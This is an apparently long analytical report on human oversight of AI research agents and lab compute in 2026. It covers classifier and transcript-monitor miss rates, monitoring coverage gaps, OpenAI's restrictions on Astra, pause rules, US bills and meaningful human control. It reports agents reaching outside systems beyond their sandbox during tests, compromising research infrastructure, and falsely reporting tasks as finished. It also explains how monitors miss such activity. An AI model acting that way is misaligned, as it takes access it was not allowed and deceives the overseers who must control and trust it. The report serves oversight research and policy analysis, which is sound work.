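Data from real use supports the same conclusion, but less firmly. Among sessions flagged by Anthropic's safety systems, 6.3% of those with manual approval contained a seriously harmful action that the user hadn't explicitly requested, compared with 2.4% of those in auto mode. This evidence is weaker because users chose their own mode, so the two groups may have been doing different work, and because an AI model graded the harm.

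Apollo Research tested the classifier with artificial attacks. The classifier missed 12% of them before Anthropic strengthened it and 7% afterward. Anthropic still recommends that people themselves review high-stakes changes to production infrastructure, which would seem to include commands that can end other people's training runs.

### Review of records afterwards

Automatic checks assess one action at a time. A monitor that reads the full transcript of an agent's session can find a pattern in actions that each looked harmless, and it doesn't slow the agent down. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026) treats this kind of monitoring separately from measures that block an action, such as sandboxes, classifiers and code review.

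The drawback of weekly review is that problems can go unnoticed for days. An agent with 64 chips could run the learning-rate test 14 times in a week, using 10,752 GPU-hours, before reviewers found a bug in the script.

Sometimes the delay is much longer. In July 2026, Anthropic disclosed three incidents in which its models gained unauthorised access to outside computer systems during security tests. The models' instructions described a simulation without internet access, but a configuration error connected the models to the real internet. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) explains that the company found the three cases by searching about 141,000 transcripts. That search left out a set of transcripts that also involved internet access, one of which contained a fourth incident from January. Anthropic found it only in August, while gathering transcripts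 for METR.

Anthropic then searched roughly 481 million transcripts. A simple scan for signs of internet access picked out 9.2 million, or about 2%, and Claude's review of those found the same four incidents and no others of similar severity. Going by Anthropic's account, the monitor missed the January session because that session had never been in the search, so a more accurate monitor would have missed it too.

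Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) attributes the July disclosures partly to a failure of operational security. Abdullahi's *Anthropic Tightens Claude Security After Live-System Tests* (2026) reports that the company's changes included real-time monitoring. The disclosures involved security tests rather than research jobs, but a lab that reviews research agents' transcripts can leave some out in the same way.

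### Anthropic's figures for August 2026

In September 2026, alongside its R&D Automation Index, Anthropic published figures on how it had overseen its agents in August. It reported running roughly 30,000 agents simultaneously and monitoring more than a billion decisions. Automatic checks blocked about one decision in 47,000, and people reviewed the blocked actions within a week. Separately, monitors flagged about 100,000 transcripts a week, of which about 50 high-priority cases reached people.

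| Reported figure | What it works out to |
|---|---|
| More than a billion decisions in the month | More than 32 million a day |
| About one in 47,000 blocked | About 21,000 blocks in the month, or nearly 700 a day |
| About 100,000 transcripts flagged a week | 50 to 100 million transcripts a week, if monitors flag one or two in every thousand |
| About 50 high-priority cases for people | One in 2,000 flagged transcripts, or one in 1 to 2 million of all transcripts |

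Three people could review all the blocks. At two minutes each, 700 blocks a day take about 23 hours of work. A week's delay in reviewing a block does little harm, because the blocked action never took effect.

Reviewing 100,000 flagged transcripts a week at five minutes each would take more than 8,000 hours, or over 200 full-time staff. Anthropic therefore has to sort them automatically and give people only the few that look most serious. The agents that produced the transcripts may have kept working in the meantime.

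The two sets of figures probably cover different activity. A billion decisions a month is about 226 million a week, or only two to five for each of the 50 to 100 million transcripts. A research agent makes far more decisions than that in an ordinary session. Anthropic also monitors transcripts from training and evaluation, which may account for much of the difference, so some of the transcripts may not come from agents doing research.

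### What the August figures leave out

A block rate of one in 47,000 could mean that Anthropic's agents rarely try anything dangerous, or that the checks rarely catch it when they do. To find out which, someone has to plant known dangerous actions among the ordinary ones and count how many the checks stop.

Auto mode's published error rates allow a very rough estimate of how many dangerous actions the checks missed in August. If all 21,000 blocks were correct and the checks missed 17% of dangerous actions, about 4,400 got through. But the August block rate is nearly 200 times lower than auto mode's earlier false-alarm rate of 0.4%, so either the checks have improved a great deal or the billion decisions include many routine ones that nobody would expect a check to stop. In either case, the earlier 17% miss rate may not apply.

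The figures also count only the activity that Anthropic monitored. In *Towards embedded evaluations for AI monitoring*, monika_j and Hobbhahn (2026) say an outside evaluator should first test how much agent activity is monitored, then whether the monitors would detect an agent working against its developer and whether the monitors themselves can be trusted. They wrote after several incidents with agents that year, including the one at OpenAI in July. Labs often build monitors from their own internal models, so an agent and its monitor may share weaknesses.

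Monitoring coverage has failed at least once at Anthropic. According to thezvi's *Anthropic Risk Report*, the company's August risk report disclosed a case of unrestricted, unmonitored agents with access to sensitive resources. If no monitor was running, the billion decisions can't include the ones those agents made.

None of the figures is a good measure of whether an experiment was worth its compute. Suppose an agent repeats last month's run by mistake, using 768 GPU-hours. It has permission to use the chips, the command destroys nothing, and the user asked for learning-rate experiments. A check for dangerous or unauthorised actions should let the run through, and a transcript monitor would find no misconduct to flag.

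Only someone who knows the research question can catch that kind of waste reliably, either by reading the plan beforehand or by asking afterwards what the run added. Halving the number of dangerous actions that get through might therefore not improve Anthropic's use of chips at all. The safety checks also don't address who chooses the direction of the research.

### METR's October 2026 review

Anthropic argued in its risk report that, as of July 2026, the risk of catastrophic harm from misalignment (models acting against their developers' intentions) was low. In October, three METR researchers assessed that argument in *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes, 2026). They thought it was probably right, but mainly because the models' capabilities were limited, and they gave less weight to Anthropic's safeguards and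 training.

Jurkovic and colleagues described the report as "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment" and were not confident that Anthropic's methods would detect a higher risk. Examples that Anthropic had included only in the report's private version led them to think the company's monitoring was weaker than public evidence suggested.

That criticism is hard to dismiss because it comes from people who had seen more than the public had. But outsiders can't judge the examples for themselves, and METR didn't test the monitors. Its researchers worked only from Anthropic's internal report and called their review relatively lightweight. Anthropic could veto the review or redact any part of it, but it redacted nothing, and its feedback led to minor changes that didn't change any of the conclusions.

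Anthropic announced wider access for METR five days before the review appeared. From 15 October, a METR team of six could use internal tools and systems on nearly the same terms as Anthropic's risk-assessment staff. 春夏冬 (2026) reports in *アンソロピック、第三者評価機関METRの6人に社員並みの社内権限 リスク分析の公表に拒否権持たず* that Anthropic has no veto over what the team publishes about risk. Jurkovic and colleagues had started under the older terms and didn't have this access, which could let evaluators look for unmonitored agents and measure how often the checks fail. Apollo Research has announced a first pilot of similar work inside OpenAI.

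The miss rate a lab measures for its monitors may soon be out of date. The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) tests frontier models before their release and tracks the properties that make them possible to monitor. *Evidence & Trends in AI Monitorability* (Taylor, Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues, December 2026) reported that many of these properties were weakening, some faster than the institute had expected. AISI's *Technical primer* (2026) adds that many monitoring techniques are new and that researchers don't yet understand their limits well. A lab that tested its monitors on older models would have to test them again on the models that now submit its jobs.

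## Who can stop or restrict experiments

Stopping a whole kind of experiment requires authority over many teams, while cancelling one job takes a single command. In the best public example, OpenAI restricted work on its newest models for several weeks in the summer of 2026. OpenAI says it made those decisions itself. Three bills in the US Congress would let the federal government make some such decisions.

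### OpenAI's restrictions in July and August 2026

In July 2026, agents that OpenAI was testing compromised the company's research infrastructure and reached outside systems. *Hugging Face drops in-depth hack report, while OpenAI gives us 7 bullets* (Forlini, 2026) dates the attack to 9–13 July.

OpenAI's first response was broad. On its research clusters, it paused runs in which a frontier model could execute code or use tools that might reach the internet. On 20 July it shut down the container service it used for training, which provided closed-off environments where models could run the code they wrote for practice. The attack had ended a week earlier. OpenAI had the power to stop the agents, but could not use it until somebody discovered what they had done.

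OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) explains that the company restored a limited way to run code fairly quickly, then decided workload by workload what could resume. The container service came back with significant new restrictions. Meanwhile, compute for reinforcement learning, the training stage where a model attempts tasks and learns from its scores, fell sharply as teams rebuilt their workflows.

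OpenAI also paused RL for two weeks on its latest models meant for release. Some work on Astra, its most capable upcoming model, continued between 20 July and 6 August. Most of the GPUs in Astra's RL experiments during that period went to testing the new safety and security measures.

On 7 August, preliminary evidence suggested that Astra might have reached the "Critical" level of hacking ability in the Preparedness Framework, OpenAI's rules for dangerous capabilities. From then on, OpenAI allowed Astra to run only in higher-security research environments and required monitoring whenever the model used tools. Cyber-related work with other models had to meet the same security standard.

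Eleven days later, many Astra workloads were still waiting to move to the new environments, and OpenAI's largest planned RL run was on hold while smaller runs tested the safeguards. The company moved safety and alignment work first, so a safety researcher could get back to Astra before a colleague who wanted to make it more capable, regardless of how much quota the colleague's team had left.

The restrictions delayed Astra, but by early September OpenAI had begun to release it as GPT-6 Astra, according to *OpenAI details how AI is accelerating its own work* (Kahn, 2026). Astra was the first model OpenAI had rated "critical" for cybersecurity risk.

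The safeguards also use chips. OpenAI estimates that its new monitoring adds roughly 20% to the inference compute of the workloads it covers, although the figure varies a lot between workloads. At that rate, a group of agents whose models need 1,000 chips would need about 200 more for the monitors.

### Where Astra's chips went

In the week after 7 August, the GPU allocation of Astra-class models fell by a further 59.2%, while the allocation of other models rose by 17.2%. OpenAI reports that the increase offset about 85% of the decline and left the total largely unchanged.

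OpenAI didn't publish the number of GPUs, but its percentages are enough to work out the relative amounts. What follows is a derivation, not a figure from the company. Let A be Astra's allocation in the week before and O the allocation of all other models:

0.172 × O = 0.85 × 0.592 × A

O is therefore about 2.93 times A, and Astra's share of the total was 1 ÷ 3.93, or about a quarter. If the total in the week before was 100, the change looks like this:

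| | Week before | Week after |
|---|---|---|
| Astra-class models | 25.5 | 10.4 |
| Other models | 74.5 | 87.3 |
| Total | 100 | 97.7 |

The total fell by only about 2.3%. The 85% offset is rounded, but the result doesn't depend on it much. An offset of 80% would give Astra 27% of the earlier total and a fall of 3.2%. With an offset of 90%, the figures would be 24% and 1.4%.

These numbers cover one week and only the RL workloads that OpenAI analysed, so Astra's share of the company's total research compute may have been very different. A quarter is probably not Astra's normal share of RL compute either, because the July restrictions had already cut its allocation. Most of Astra's RL compute in the preceding weeks had gone to testing safeguards, so part of the August fall could be due to some of those tests finishing.

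### Restricting a model and reducing research

If the invented cluster of 1,000 GPUs had followed the same pattern, Astra's use would have dropped from about 6,100 GPU-hours a day to 2,500. Other models would have used about 3,100 of the 3,600 GPU-hours this freed, enough for four more learning-rate tests a day. The researcher with the learning-rate schedule, who works on a small model, might have noticed only a shorter wait in the queue.

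When one job can't run on a shared cluster, the scheduler normally starts another. OpenAI had anecdotal reports of researchers similarly moving compute to other work when they could no longer use it for restricted work.

July was different because OpenAI shut down a service that RL training depended on regardless of the model. Teams that lost their containers couldn't continue the same experiments by switching to a smaller model, and RL compute fell sharply. The freed chips may have gone to other work, but OpenAI's figures don't cover its research outside RL.

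Whether the August restriction worked depends on what it was for. If OpenAI wanted to keep a model with dangerous hacking skills out of weakly protected environments, the work running on its other chips didn't matter. The restriction was much less effective at slowing AI progress, because researchers can find an improvement on another model and apply it to Astra later. It may have slowed progress a little, since some ideas can be shown to work only in experiments on the largest models, which were the hardest to run that month.

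The Next Web's *OpenAI’s chief scientist says no lab should keep scaling at maximum speed* uses the figures to judge how much a safety restriction achieves at a company that wants it to succeed. That judgment is too harsh on OpenAI, because the company was restricting Astra rather than research in general. But it is a fair warning to anyone who hopes to slow the field by restricting one model at a time, since a company less interested in slowing down could presumably find substitutes at least as quickly.

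Research would shrink only if total research compute were limited, or if a lab left chips idle or used them to serve customers. OpenAI similarly concludes that discussions about the pace of AI should cover what happens to compute under new controls. Dean and Larsen's proposed compute log would show whether GPU-hours had left capabilities research or only moved between models.

A lab can also restrict experiments by type instead of by model. After its own security incidents, Anthropic set practices for outside partners who run cyber evaluations with their own tools. It reasoned that these tests reward a model for persistence and for working around obstacles, and that partners run them many thousands of times. Customers who use models with normal safeguards don't have to follow the practices. A restriction like this leaves almost all other research untouched, so it disrupts the lab little and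 slows research overall even less than restricting a model does.

### Who can pause a run at OpenAI

Under OpenAI's August rules, the monitoring system pages the safety, security and research teams if it finds a likely violation of a critical security boundary. If the teams can't conclusively establish within 30 minutes that the alarm is false, OpenAI expects them to pause the activity.

Under OpenAI's rule, uncertainty is enough to stop an experiment, and a research team that wants to keep its run going has half an hour to find an innocent explanation. In an ordinary dispute, the job would keep running while whoever wanted to stop it made the case.

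The company aims to send an alert within 30 minutes of the monitoring system detecting a problem, so up to an hour could pass before anyone stops the run. The learning-rate test would use 64 GPU-hours in that time, which is a trivial loss, but an agent that has left its sandbox can do a great deal in an hour.

The rule also depends on people, since OpenAI "expects" the teams to pause the activity. This is weaker than software that pauses it automatically and restarts it only with permission. The rule also works only where there is monitoring. Before the July incident, OpenAI had concentrated its monitoring on internal use of its frontier models and on frontier RL runs, and had not monitored every training run in which a model could use tools.

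A shutdown as large as the one in July interrupts the work of many teams that have done nothing wrong. OpenAI does not say in either of its two accounts who ordered the shutdown, or who could overrule a team that wanted to keep a run paused. The company says people decide whether to scale or pause, which could mean anything from one executive's decision to a formal vote.

### Voluntary commitments and existing rules

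OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, wants auditors, government agencies and international bodies to enforce the labs' own safety frameworks, which would become mandatory. In an essay that Kahn describes, he wrote that no lab had solved alignment and monitoring well enough to keep scaling at maximum speed for much longer. He hopes labs will slow down voluntarily until there are shared safety standards.

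In the essay, Pachocki also writes that the strongest reason to train much smarter models quickly is the need to build defences, presumably including defences against other AI systems. Kahn calls this circular because it answers dangerous AI with more powerful AI. A lab could reconcile the two positions by slowing its riskiest training while continuing defensive work, much as OpenAI did when it moved safety workloads first. But someone has to decide which work is defensive, and a team that wants its chips back has a reason to call its experiments defensive.

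In the United States, the main federal arrangement is a voluntary agreement, the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, which OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia and xAI (now SpaceXAI) signed on 29 September 2026. Hiscott and Hendrycks (2026) note in *AISN #83* that "super intelligence" is President Trump's preferred name for AI in general. The accord covers internal controls, audits and board oversight, according to Mascellino (2026) in *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*.

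Stan (2026) reports in *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’* that the companies have since agreed to hire external safety auditors by 31 December and have set dates in January for control standards and board reviews. The board reviews may matter most for internal experiments, because a company's directors can overrule its executives, whereas an auditor who objects to an experiment can only report it unless the company grants the auditor more authority.

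The best-known rules outside federal law are California's SB 53, New York's RAISE Act and the European Union's code of practice for general-purpose AI. *Toward a Federal Framework*, a comparison by the Washington think tank CSIS, finds an emerging consensus in state and international regulation that companies should adopt and publish safety frameworks, which describe the dangers a company tests for and what it will do if it finds them.

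A safety framework can affect internal research. In August, the "Critical" threshold in OpenAI's Preparedness Framework led to new limits on Astra. But OpenAI wrote that threshold, judged the evidence and chose the response. It also concluded that month that it needed safeguards beyond its current framework. A rule requiring a company to follow its published framework is therefore only as strict as the framework, and gives officials little to enforce against a danger the company didn't anticipate.

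California is still working out how to apply SB 53, more than a year after the law passed. In the Carnegie Endowment report *Trust but Verify*, Ziosi (2026) argues that the state's choices will affect how the rest of the country and other governments regulate AI. For a time, Congress seemed more likely to weaken such laws than add to them. An earlier federal draft, the Great American AI Act, would have overridden state laws on AI model development for three years, according to the Future of Privacy Forum's *Frontier AI Goes Federal*.

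### Three bills in Congress

By early December 2026, members of Congress had put forward three major bills on frontier AI, none of which is law. Each would create a regulator in the Commerce Department, set up a system to evaluate advanced models and let the government block dangerous ones. None would override stronger state laws (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026, *The strongest AI bills yet*).

| Bill | Main sponsor or sponsors | Who would test models | Distinctive power |
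|---|---|---|---|
| SAFE AI Act (discussion draft) | Beyer, Jacobs and Maloy | Government evaluators inside the companies | Limits on the growth of capabilities or of the inputs to development |
| MONITOR Act | Schiff | Independent organisations | A model needs approval before release |
| FRONTIER Act (revised) | Trahan | Independent organisations | Power to block dangerous models, but no binding federal safety standards |

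Senator Adam Schiff announced the newest proposal, the MONITOR Act, on 3 December (Targeted News Service). Hashim and colleagues write that it would in effect turn the Trump administration's current approach into a formal licensing system. Requiring a licence to release a model would give the government strong power over products, but on its own it wouldn't stop a lab from using an unlicensed model as a research agent. The lab could run experiments with that model for months before it needed approval.

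The FRONTIER Act has changed since July, when Representative Jay Obernolte, a Republican, introduced it with Democratic support. Ripon Advance's *Obernolte, Franklin offer bipartisan bill to set national rules for advanced AI* (2026) reports that the original would have set national standards for audits, incident reporting and risk assessments, so that rules wouldn't vary by state. Representative Lori Trahan, a Democrat who cosponsored the original, leads the revised bill, and Obernolte hasn't formally joined it.

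The SAFE AI Act would reach furthest into the labs. Government evaluators would test models before internal as well as external deployment, so a company couldn't avoid the tests by using a model only internally. The Act's coverage would depend heavily on what counts as internal deployment. If it means giving staff access to a finished model, a model still in training could run agents and use tools long before its first government test. The learning-rate test would almost certainly fall outside the rule, because nobody deploys the small model it produces.

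The draft would also let CAISI, the federal government's centre for AI standards and testing, require companies to limit how fast their capabilities grow or the resources they put into developing frontier models. Compute is the obvious resource to limit. A compute limit comes closer than any other power in the three bills to reducing research as a whole, because a company couldn't get around a cap on total compute by switching from Astra to another model. But if the cap covered only compute for "frontier models", a lab could run its experiments on smaller models and apply the results to frontier ones.

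CAISI could also require "specified levels of meaningful human oversight". Hashim and colleagues think this would in effect allow CAISI to ban fully automated AI research. "Meaningful" is hard to specify, since a person who approves 200 jobs a day nominally provides oversight but, going by Anthropic's test of approval requests, will probably miss a bad one.

The bill's sponsors describe it as a minimum that states can exceed. In *Jacobs, Maloy, Beyer Release Outline For Sweeping, Bipartisan AI Safety Legislation* (2026), published by her office, Congresswoman Sara Jacobs also promised civil penalties and an emergency power to stop models that pose a serious and immediate danger. The Commerce Secretary would get that power almost at once, but most of the other measures would take 18 months to start. Even if Congress passed the bill this month, those measures would begin in the middle of 2028,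 after the March 2028 date by which OpenAI wants to have an automated AI researcher.

Another proposal, a bipartisan House bill from July, deals only with emergencies. It would require AI companies to have a "kill switch" and let the Department of Homeland Security order a model's shutdown in certain situations, as Roll Call's *AI companies would need ‘kill switch’ under new bipartisan bill* (2026) reports. Such an order against Astra in August would have stopped all of Astra's experiments instead of about 59% of the GPU allocation, but the company could have given the freed chips to other models, as OpenAI did.

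### Evaluators inside the labs

An official who can halt a model needs to know that something is wrong with it, and companies usually learn this first. In the autumn of 2026, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, proposed that AI companies bring in embedded evaluators, outside experts who work within a company with access similar to an employee's. Anthropic committed to this without waiting for its rivals and has begun working with them, including a METR team that got access in October.

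*We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026) includes embedded evaluators among its five principles for legislation. The others are risk assessments, testing and auditing, speed limits to prevent AI from improving itself without people, and control of the overall pace. Amodei thinks the industry has to slow down enough to manage the risks, but considers a complete stop to AI development neither feasible nor desirable, partly because authoritarian states might then build powerful AI first.

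Amodei also has a theory of why other companies might copy a voluntary step. Anthropic asks new recruits to tell the companies they turned down which of its safety practices attracted them, and Amodei says those companies then become much more interested in the practice. This is plausible for a small measure like hosting a few evaluators, but less so for one that sets a company's frontier training back several weeks while its rivals continue. Amodei's call for legislation also suggests that competition for staff isn't enough.

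Embedded evaluators can see much more than the public can, but this access doesn't give them authority over experiments. An evaluator who finds a dangerous run can warn the company and, if the company has given up its veto over disclosure, tell the public. The SAFE AI Act would go further by having evaluators work on the government's behalf and letting the Commerce Secretary act on what they found.

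An evaluator with access to the scheduler's records could also check claims about reallocation. OpenAI's figures for the week after 7 August come from OpenAI alone. Someone inside the company could have compared them with the GPU-hours each class of model used and extended the count beyond RL. Other models in the analysis didn't take up 15% of Astra's lost allocation, and the same person could have found out whether that share went to other research or sat idle. The company must still consent to such a check, and METR lost Anthropic's consent partway through checking that company's compute split.

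## Whether people still choose which experiments run

A lab can keep the power to stop any experiment and still let its agents make all the choices about which ones run. On the hypothetical cluster with 20 people and 200 agents, a person could be able to stop any job without ever having thought of an experiment, compared two or rejected one.

Whether those 20 people control research compute depends on how control is defined. Substantive control means that people set the aims and limits, know what is running, can refuse or stop it, and judge it on their own grounds. A lab can meet three of these conditions without meeting the remaining one.

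| Test | How a team passes it with the learning-rate experiment | How a team fails it |
|---|---|---|
| People set the aims and limits | Someone decides that the team needs a lower error and may spend 768 GPU-hours on it | An agent writes both the aim and the budget request, and a person signs them |
| People know what is running | The researcher can find out which schedule the job is testing, and why | The job list has 200 entries called "sweep" |
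| People can refuse or stop it | The researcher can cancel the job and sometimes does cancel one | The researcher has the command but never the time or the standing to use it |
| People judge it on grounds of their own | The researcher checks the error curve against last month's run | The researcher has only the agent's summary |

A researcher can use an agent's chart and still judge on their own grounds, as long as some of the evidence comes from elsewhere, such as a raw log, a test the agent couldn't see or a colleague's rerun.

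Chan and colleagues define oversight of AI research as understanding the process and exercising informed control over it. By that definition, a person who can cancel any job but doesn't know what the jobs are for isn't exercising oversight.

### Meaningful human control

The usual standard for this kind of question comes from the debate about autonomous weapons, which select and attack targets without further human intervention. Many governments agreed that such weapons should stay under "meaningful human control", but nobody had a detailed theory of what the phrase meant. *Meaningful Human Control over Autonomous Systems* (Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven, 2018) proposes one, and argues that having a person in the loop is not enough because that person may only press a button when a light comes on.

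"Meaningful Human Control over Autonomous Systems" proposes two necessary conditions for such control. Under the tracking condition, the system has to respond to the relevant human reasons, so that its behaviour would change if those reasons changed. Under the tracing condition, at least one person who designs or uses the system has to be able to understand what it can do and that others may hold them responsible for its effects.

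A system can fail the tracking condition while giving all the right answers. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven describe an image classifier that told wolves from huskies by the snow in the background, because most of the wolf photos had snow in them. Similarly, an agent that picks experiments to improve its score on five-minute tests may pick the same ones its researcher would have picked for weeks. If the team then tells the agent that it cares more about whether gains hold in a model ten times the size, and the agent keeps running five-minute tests, it was following the score rather than the researcher's reasons. A lab could check for this by changing a team's written aim and counting how many of the next hundred experiments differ in kind from the earlier ones.

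The tracing condition can fail even when everyone involved is competent. In one military example, programmers know a weapon's limits but assume that commanders are responsible for using it, while commanders accept the responsibility but overestimate the weapon. The same split between knowledge and responsibility could easily occur in a lab. The people who train an agent may know that it judges long experiments poorly, without the research team responsible for the budget knowing it.

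Other philosophers have found the two conditions hard to apply. *Meaningful human control* (2021) points out that the conditions still lacked general properties that designers could build into a system. Veluwenkamp's *Reasons for Meaningful Human Control* (2022) addresses an ambiguity about which reasons a system should respond to. As Baum, Kiener and colleagues explain in *Anticipatory Human Oversight of Agentic AI* (2026), Veluwenkamp thinks a system should respond to considerations that really count for or against an action, not just to whatever motivates the person in charge. But some of those considerations may count for everybody, and a system that follows them isn't following anyone in particular. An agent might choose experiments that any good scientist would approve of, but that wouldn't show that the lab's own people were directing the research.

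Baum and colleagues reply that the relevant reasons come from a person's role. Some reasons to run an experiment apply to the head of a safety team but not to the head of a product team, so their agents should choose differently. This seems right for research compute, where executives give a team its chips for a particular purpose.

Control in this sense doesn't guarantee good research. A team can have full control over its agents and still waste computing power by ordering them to improve their scores on a worthless benchmark.

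### Why people may still be in control

Research leaders have never chosen most experiments themselves. Meta's two research clusters ran about 4 million jobs in 11 months, or roughly 12,000 a day, and no executive picked them. Leaders hired people, gave them a research area and a compute allowance, and reviewed the results. If that counted as control when employees wrote the jobs, it arguably still does when agents write them.

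A computing budget also limits a person's total use no matter how many jobs their agents submit, as long as those jobs count against the person's account. An executive who halves the budget halves what the agents can run, without having to read any proposals.

Roorda makes a military version of this argument, holding that commanders can control an autonomous weapon without deciding on each attack, provided they follow a proper targeting procedure before deploying it. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven, who discuss Roorda's work, agree that control doesn't require a person to be close to the act in time or space. But they doubt that current procedures are sufficient, because commanders may not understand the machine well enough to follow them properly.

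Baum and colleagues work out what such a procedure could look like for AI agents. They argue that approving every action would defeat the point of delegating, while watching only the totals would be too coarse. Their answer is for a person to write an agenda before the agent starts, read the record afterwards and revise the agenda for the next round. An agenda has four kinds of content, which a team working on learning-rate schedules might fill in like this:

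| Part of the agenda | Example |
|---|---|
| Purposes | Find a schedule whose advantage survives in a model ten times the size |
| Boundaries | Use at most 1,200 GPU-hours a day and leave the scoring code alone |
| Considerations | Prefer a test that could prove the idea wrong to another small tuning gain |
| Triggers for asking a person | Any job above 64 chips, or a result that contradicts an earlier one |

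Agents are in some ways easier to supervise than employees. A manager can't look up what an employee was considering at a given time, but Chan and colleagues note that agents leave extensive logs of their work. They add that a company can monitor agents continuously, which would be neither practical nor acceptable with people.

OpenAI says that people set its research priorities and judge which ideas to pursue. It found that very little of what its agents write is high-level planning, although a short instruction can direct a great deal of computing. Its stated goal is an automated researcher that works under human supervision.

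Koray Kavukcuoglu, who has led Google DeepMind since August, made a similar commitment in a *Financial Times* interview in November. He said that human supervision would not be withdrawn entirely, so that systems more capable than people don't escape control, according to the Taiwanese news report *DeepMind主管 AI已助自身改良* (羅, 2026). Agents at DeepMind already control part of the compute for the next Gemini models, and the promise is weak because a lab could keep it by having one person read a weekly report.

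### A day with 4,000 proposals and no human choice

Suppose the 20 people on the invented cluster leave all the experiments to their 200 agents. Each morning, every person approves a budget of 1,200 GPU-hours, or 120 for each of their ten agents. The agents propose 4,000 experiments of 32 GPU-hours each. The cluster has room for 750, so each agent runs three or four of its 20 proposals and drops the rest.

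By evening, people have approved every one of the 24,000 GPU-hours. They have chosen none of the 4,000 proposals and none of the 750 experiments that ran. This would be equally true of two very different labs:

| Test | Lab A | Lab B |
|---|---|---|
| Aims and limits | Each researcher writes the agenda | Agents draft the agenda and researchers approve it |
| Knowledge | Each job states its question and the result the agent expects | A dashboard shows how busy the chips are |
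| Refusal | Researchers closed two lines of work last month | Nobody remembers refusing anything |
| Judgement | Each researcher reads five random experiments a day from the raw logs | Each researcher reads the agents' evening summary |

Although Lab A and Lab B have identical budget approvals, only Lab A can reasonably claim that people have substantive control over which experiments run. The number of experiments that people personally choose is therefore a poor measure of control.

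Lab A's reading is affordable. One person's agents run 37 or 38 experiments a day. At ten minutes each, reading all of them would take more than six hours, but reading five takes 50 minutes. If a share f of the experiments has drifted from the team's aim, the chance that a random sample of n includes at least one of them is:

1 − (1 − f)ⁿ

Over a five-day week, the researcher reads 25 experiments. If a tenth of all the experiments have drifted, the researcher has a 93% chance of reading at least one that has. If only one in a hundred has drifted, the chance is 22%. Sampling therefore finds frequent problems quickly but usually misses rare ones. That is acceptable when a lapse wastes 32 GPU-hours, but not when it is dangerous, so labs also use automatic checks.

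But a researcher who reads experiments one at a time can miss a pattern. Baum and colleagues imagine an agent that handles a professor's correspondence. It has a sensible reason for declining each meeting, but over a week most of the people it turns away are students, because their requests tend to arrive at short notice. The professor would object to that pattern at once, but not to any single refusal. A research agent could similarly prefer a quick test with a clear score whenever it has a choice. All five experiments in the researcher's sample would look reasonable, but after a month the team would know nothing about larger models. Lab A's researchers should therefore also count experiments by type.

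### Where agents differ from employees

Baum and colleagues trace the delegation argument to the management writer Peter Drucker. In Drucker's account, a manager sets goals and limits beforehand and assesses performance afterwards. This works partly because employees pick up an organisation's unwritten expectations. A manager who suspects a misunderstanding can ask whether the employee sees why something matters, and the conversation usually fixes the problem. An agent asked the same question may answer perfectly and then behave as before. Baum and colleagues conclude that people have to write down much more for an agent than for an employee.

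Comparisons between agents and new employees may slightly overstate the difference. A model has been trained on far more text about research practice than any new employee has read, and without a manager's reminder, the better agents in Prime Intellect's study reran experiments that gave doubtful results. But this general knowledge doesn't include what a particular team's leader privately hopes to learn this month.

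The faster experiments run, the more computing power a misunderstanding can waste. An employee who runs five 32-GPU-hour jobs a day completes 25 in the working week between two meetings, using 800 GPU-hours. One person's ten agents, working through the weekend, run about 260 jobs and use 8,400 GPU-hours. If the agents misread the aim on Monday, they can waste all of those hours before the next meeting. A daily check would limit the waste to at most about 1,200 GPU-hours, but the researcher would have five times as many meetings.

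Copies of a model also tend to make the same mistakes. Suppose each of 200 human researchers independently has a one-in-ten chance of wrongly believing that a method never works. About 20 will believe it, and the other 180 will eventually prove them wrong. With 200 copies of one model, it's much more likely that all of them avoid the method or none do. Giving the copies different instructions can help, as Anthropic found when it assigned its nine agents separate directions, but this may not remove a belief that all the copies share.

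The same problem weakens review. Suppose a reviewer misses a fraction m of flawed experiments, and a second reviewer misses the same fraction. If ρ is the correlation between their misses, the share that gets past both is:

m² + ρm(1 − m)

With m = 0.2, the outcome depends mostly on how alike the reviewers are:

| Correlation between the reviewers' misses | Flawed experiments that both miss |
|---|---|
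| 0 (independent) | 4% |
| 0.5 | 12% |
| 1 (identical blind spots) | 20% |

If two copies of a model miss the same flaws, a review by both is no better than a review by one. A human reviewer who relies on that model's summary may not do much better, because the summary won't include flaws the model didn't notice. A lab can make reviewers less likely to miss the same flaws by using a model from a different developer or by having a person start from the raw data.

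Judging by results also has a weakness, because agents can misreport them. Baum and colleagues cite a live test by Shapira and others in which agents reported finishing a task when the system's state showed they hadn't. Employees do this too, but usually not hundreds of times a week, as agents might.

Baum and colleagues admit that their procedure can produce neat agendas and inspection records without anyone really directing the work. A system that produces a million machine-readable justifications fails their standard if no human can read them, even if every one is correct. They also limit their account of responsibility to one person supervising one or more agents. At a lab, several teams may share an agent and agents may negotiate with one another, so the account doesn't yet cover the most common hard cases.

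### Choosing from an agent's list

Even a researcher who personally selects every experiment may have little influence over which ones run. Suppose an agent generates ideas for 200 experiments and shows the researcher the ten it ranks highest, and the researcher picks three. The agent has rejected 190 ideas, compared with the researcher's seven. The researcher never sees those 190, even if they include the most original idea.

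Choosing among ideas becomes more necessary as they become easier to produce. Anthropic reports that its employees, working with highly capable models, have produced far more ideas and initiatives than the company can pursue. It expects the hard part to become deciding which experiments are worth running, because carrying one out now takes almost no human time. Human code review is already a bottleneck there.

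The researcher could gain more influence by writing down two or three ideas before looking at the agent's list, or by asking for three random entries from the rejected 190 alongside the best ten. Either habit takes a few minutes and shows whether the agent's filter is rejecting ideas the researcher would want.

Competition discourages such habits. In the *Financial Times* interview (Arabic edition by موريس, 2026, *«ديب مايند»: نماذجنا للذكاء الاصطناعي تطور نفسها*), Kavukcuoglu called leadership in AI the company's top priority. The News International's *Google DeepMind chief credits AI betterment for faster Gemini releases* (2026) reports that he attributes the lab's faster releases partly to AI that helps design, train and debug its successors. A rival that takes longer to review each step would presumably release less often.

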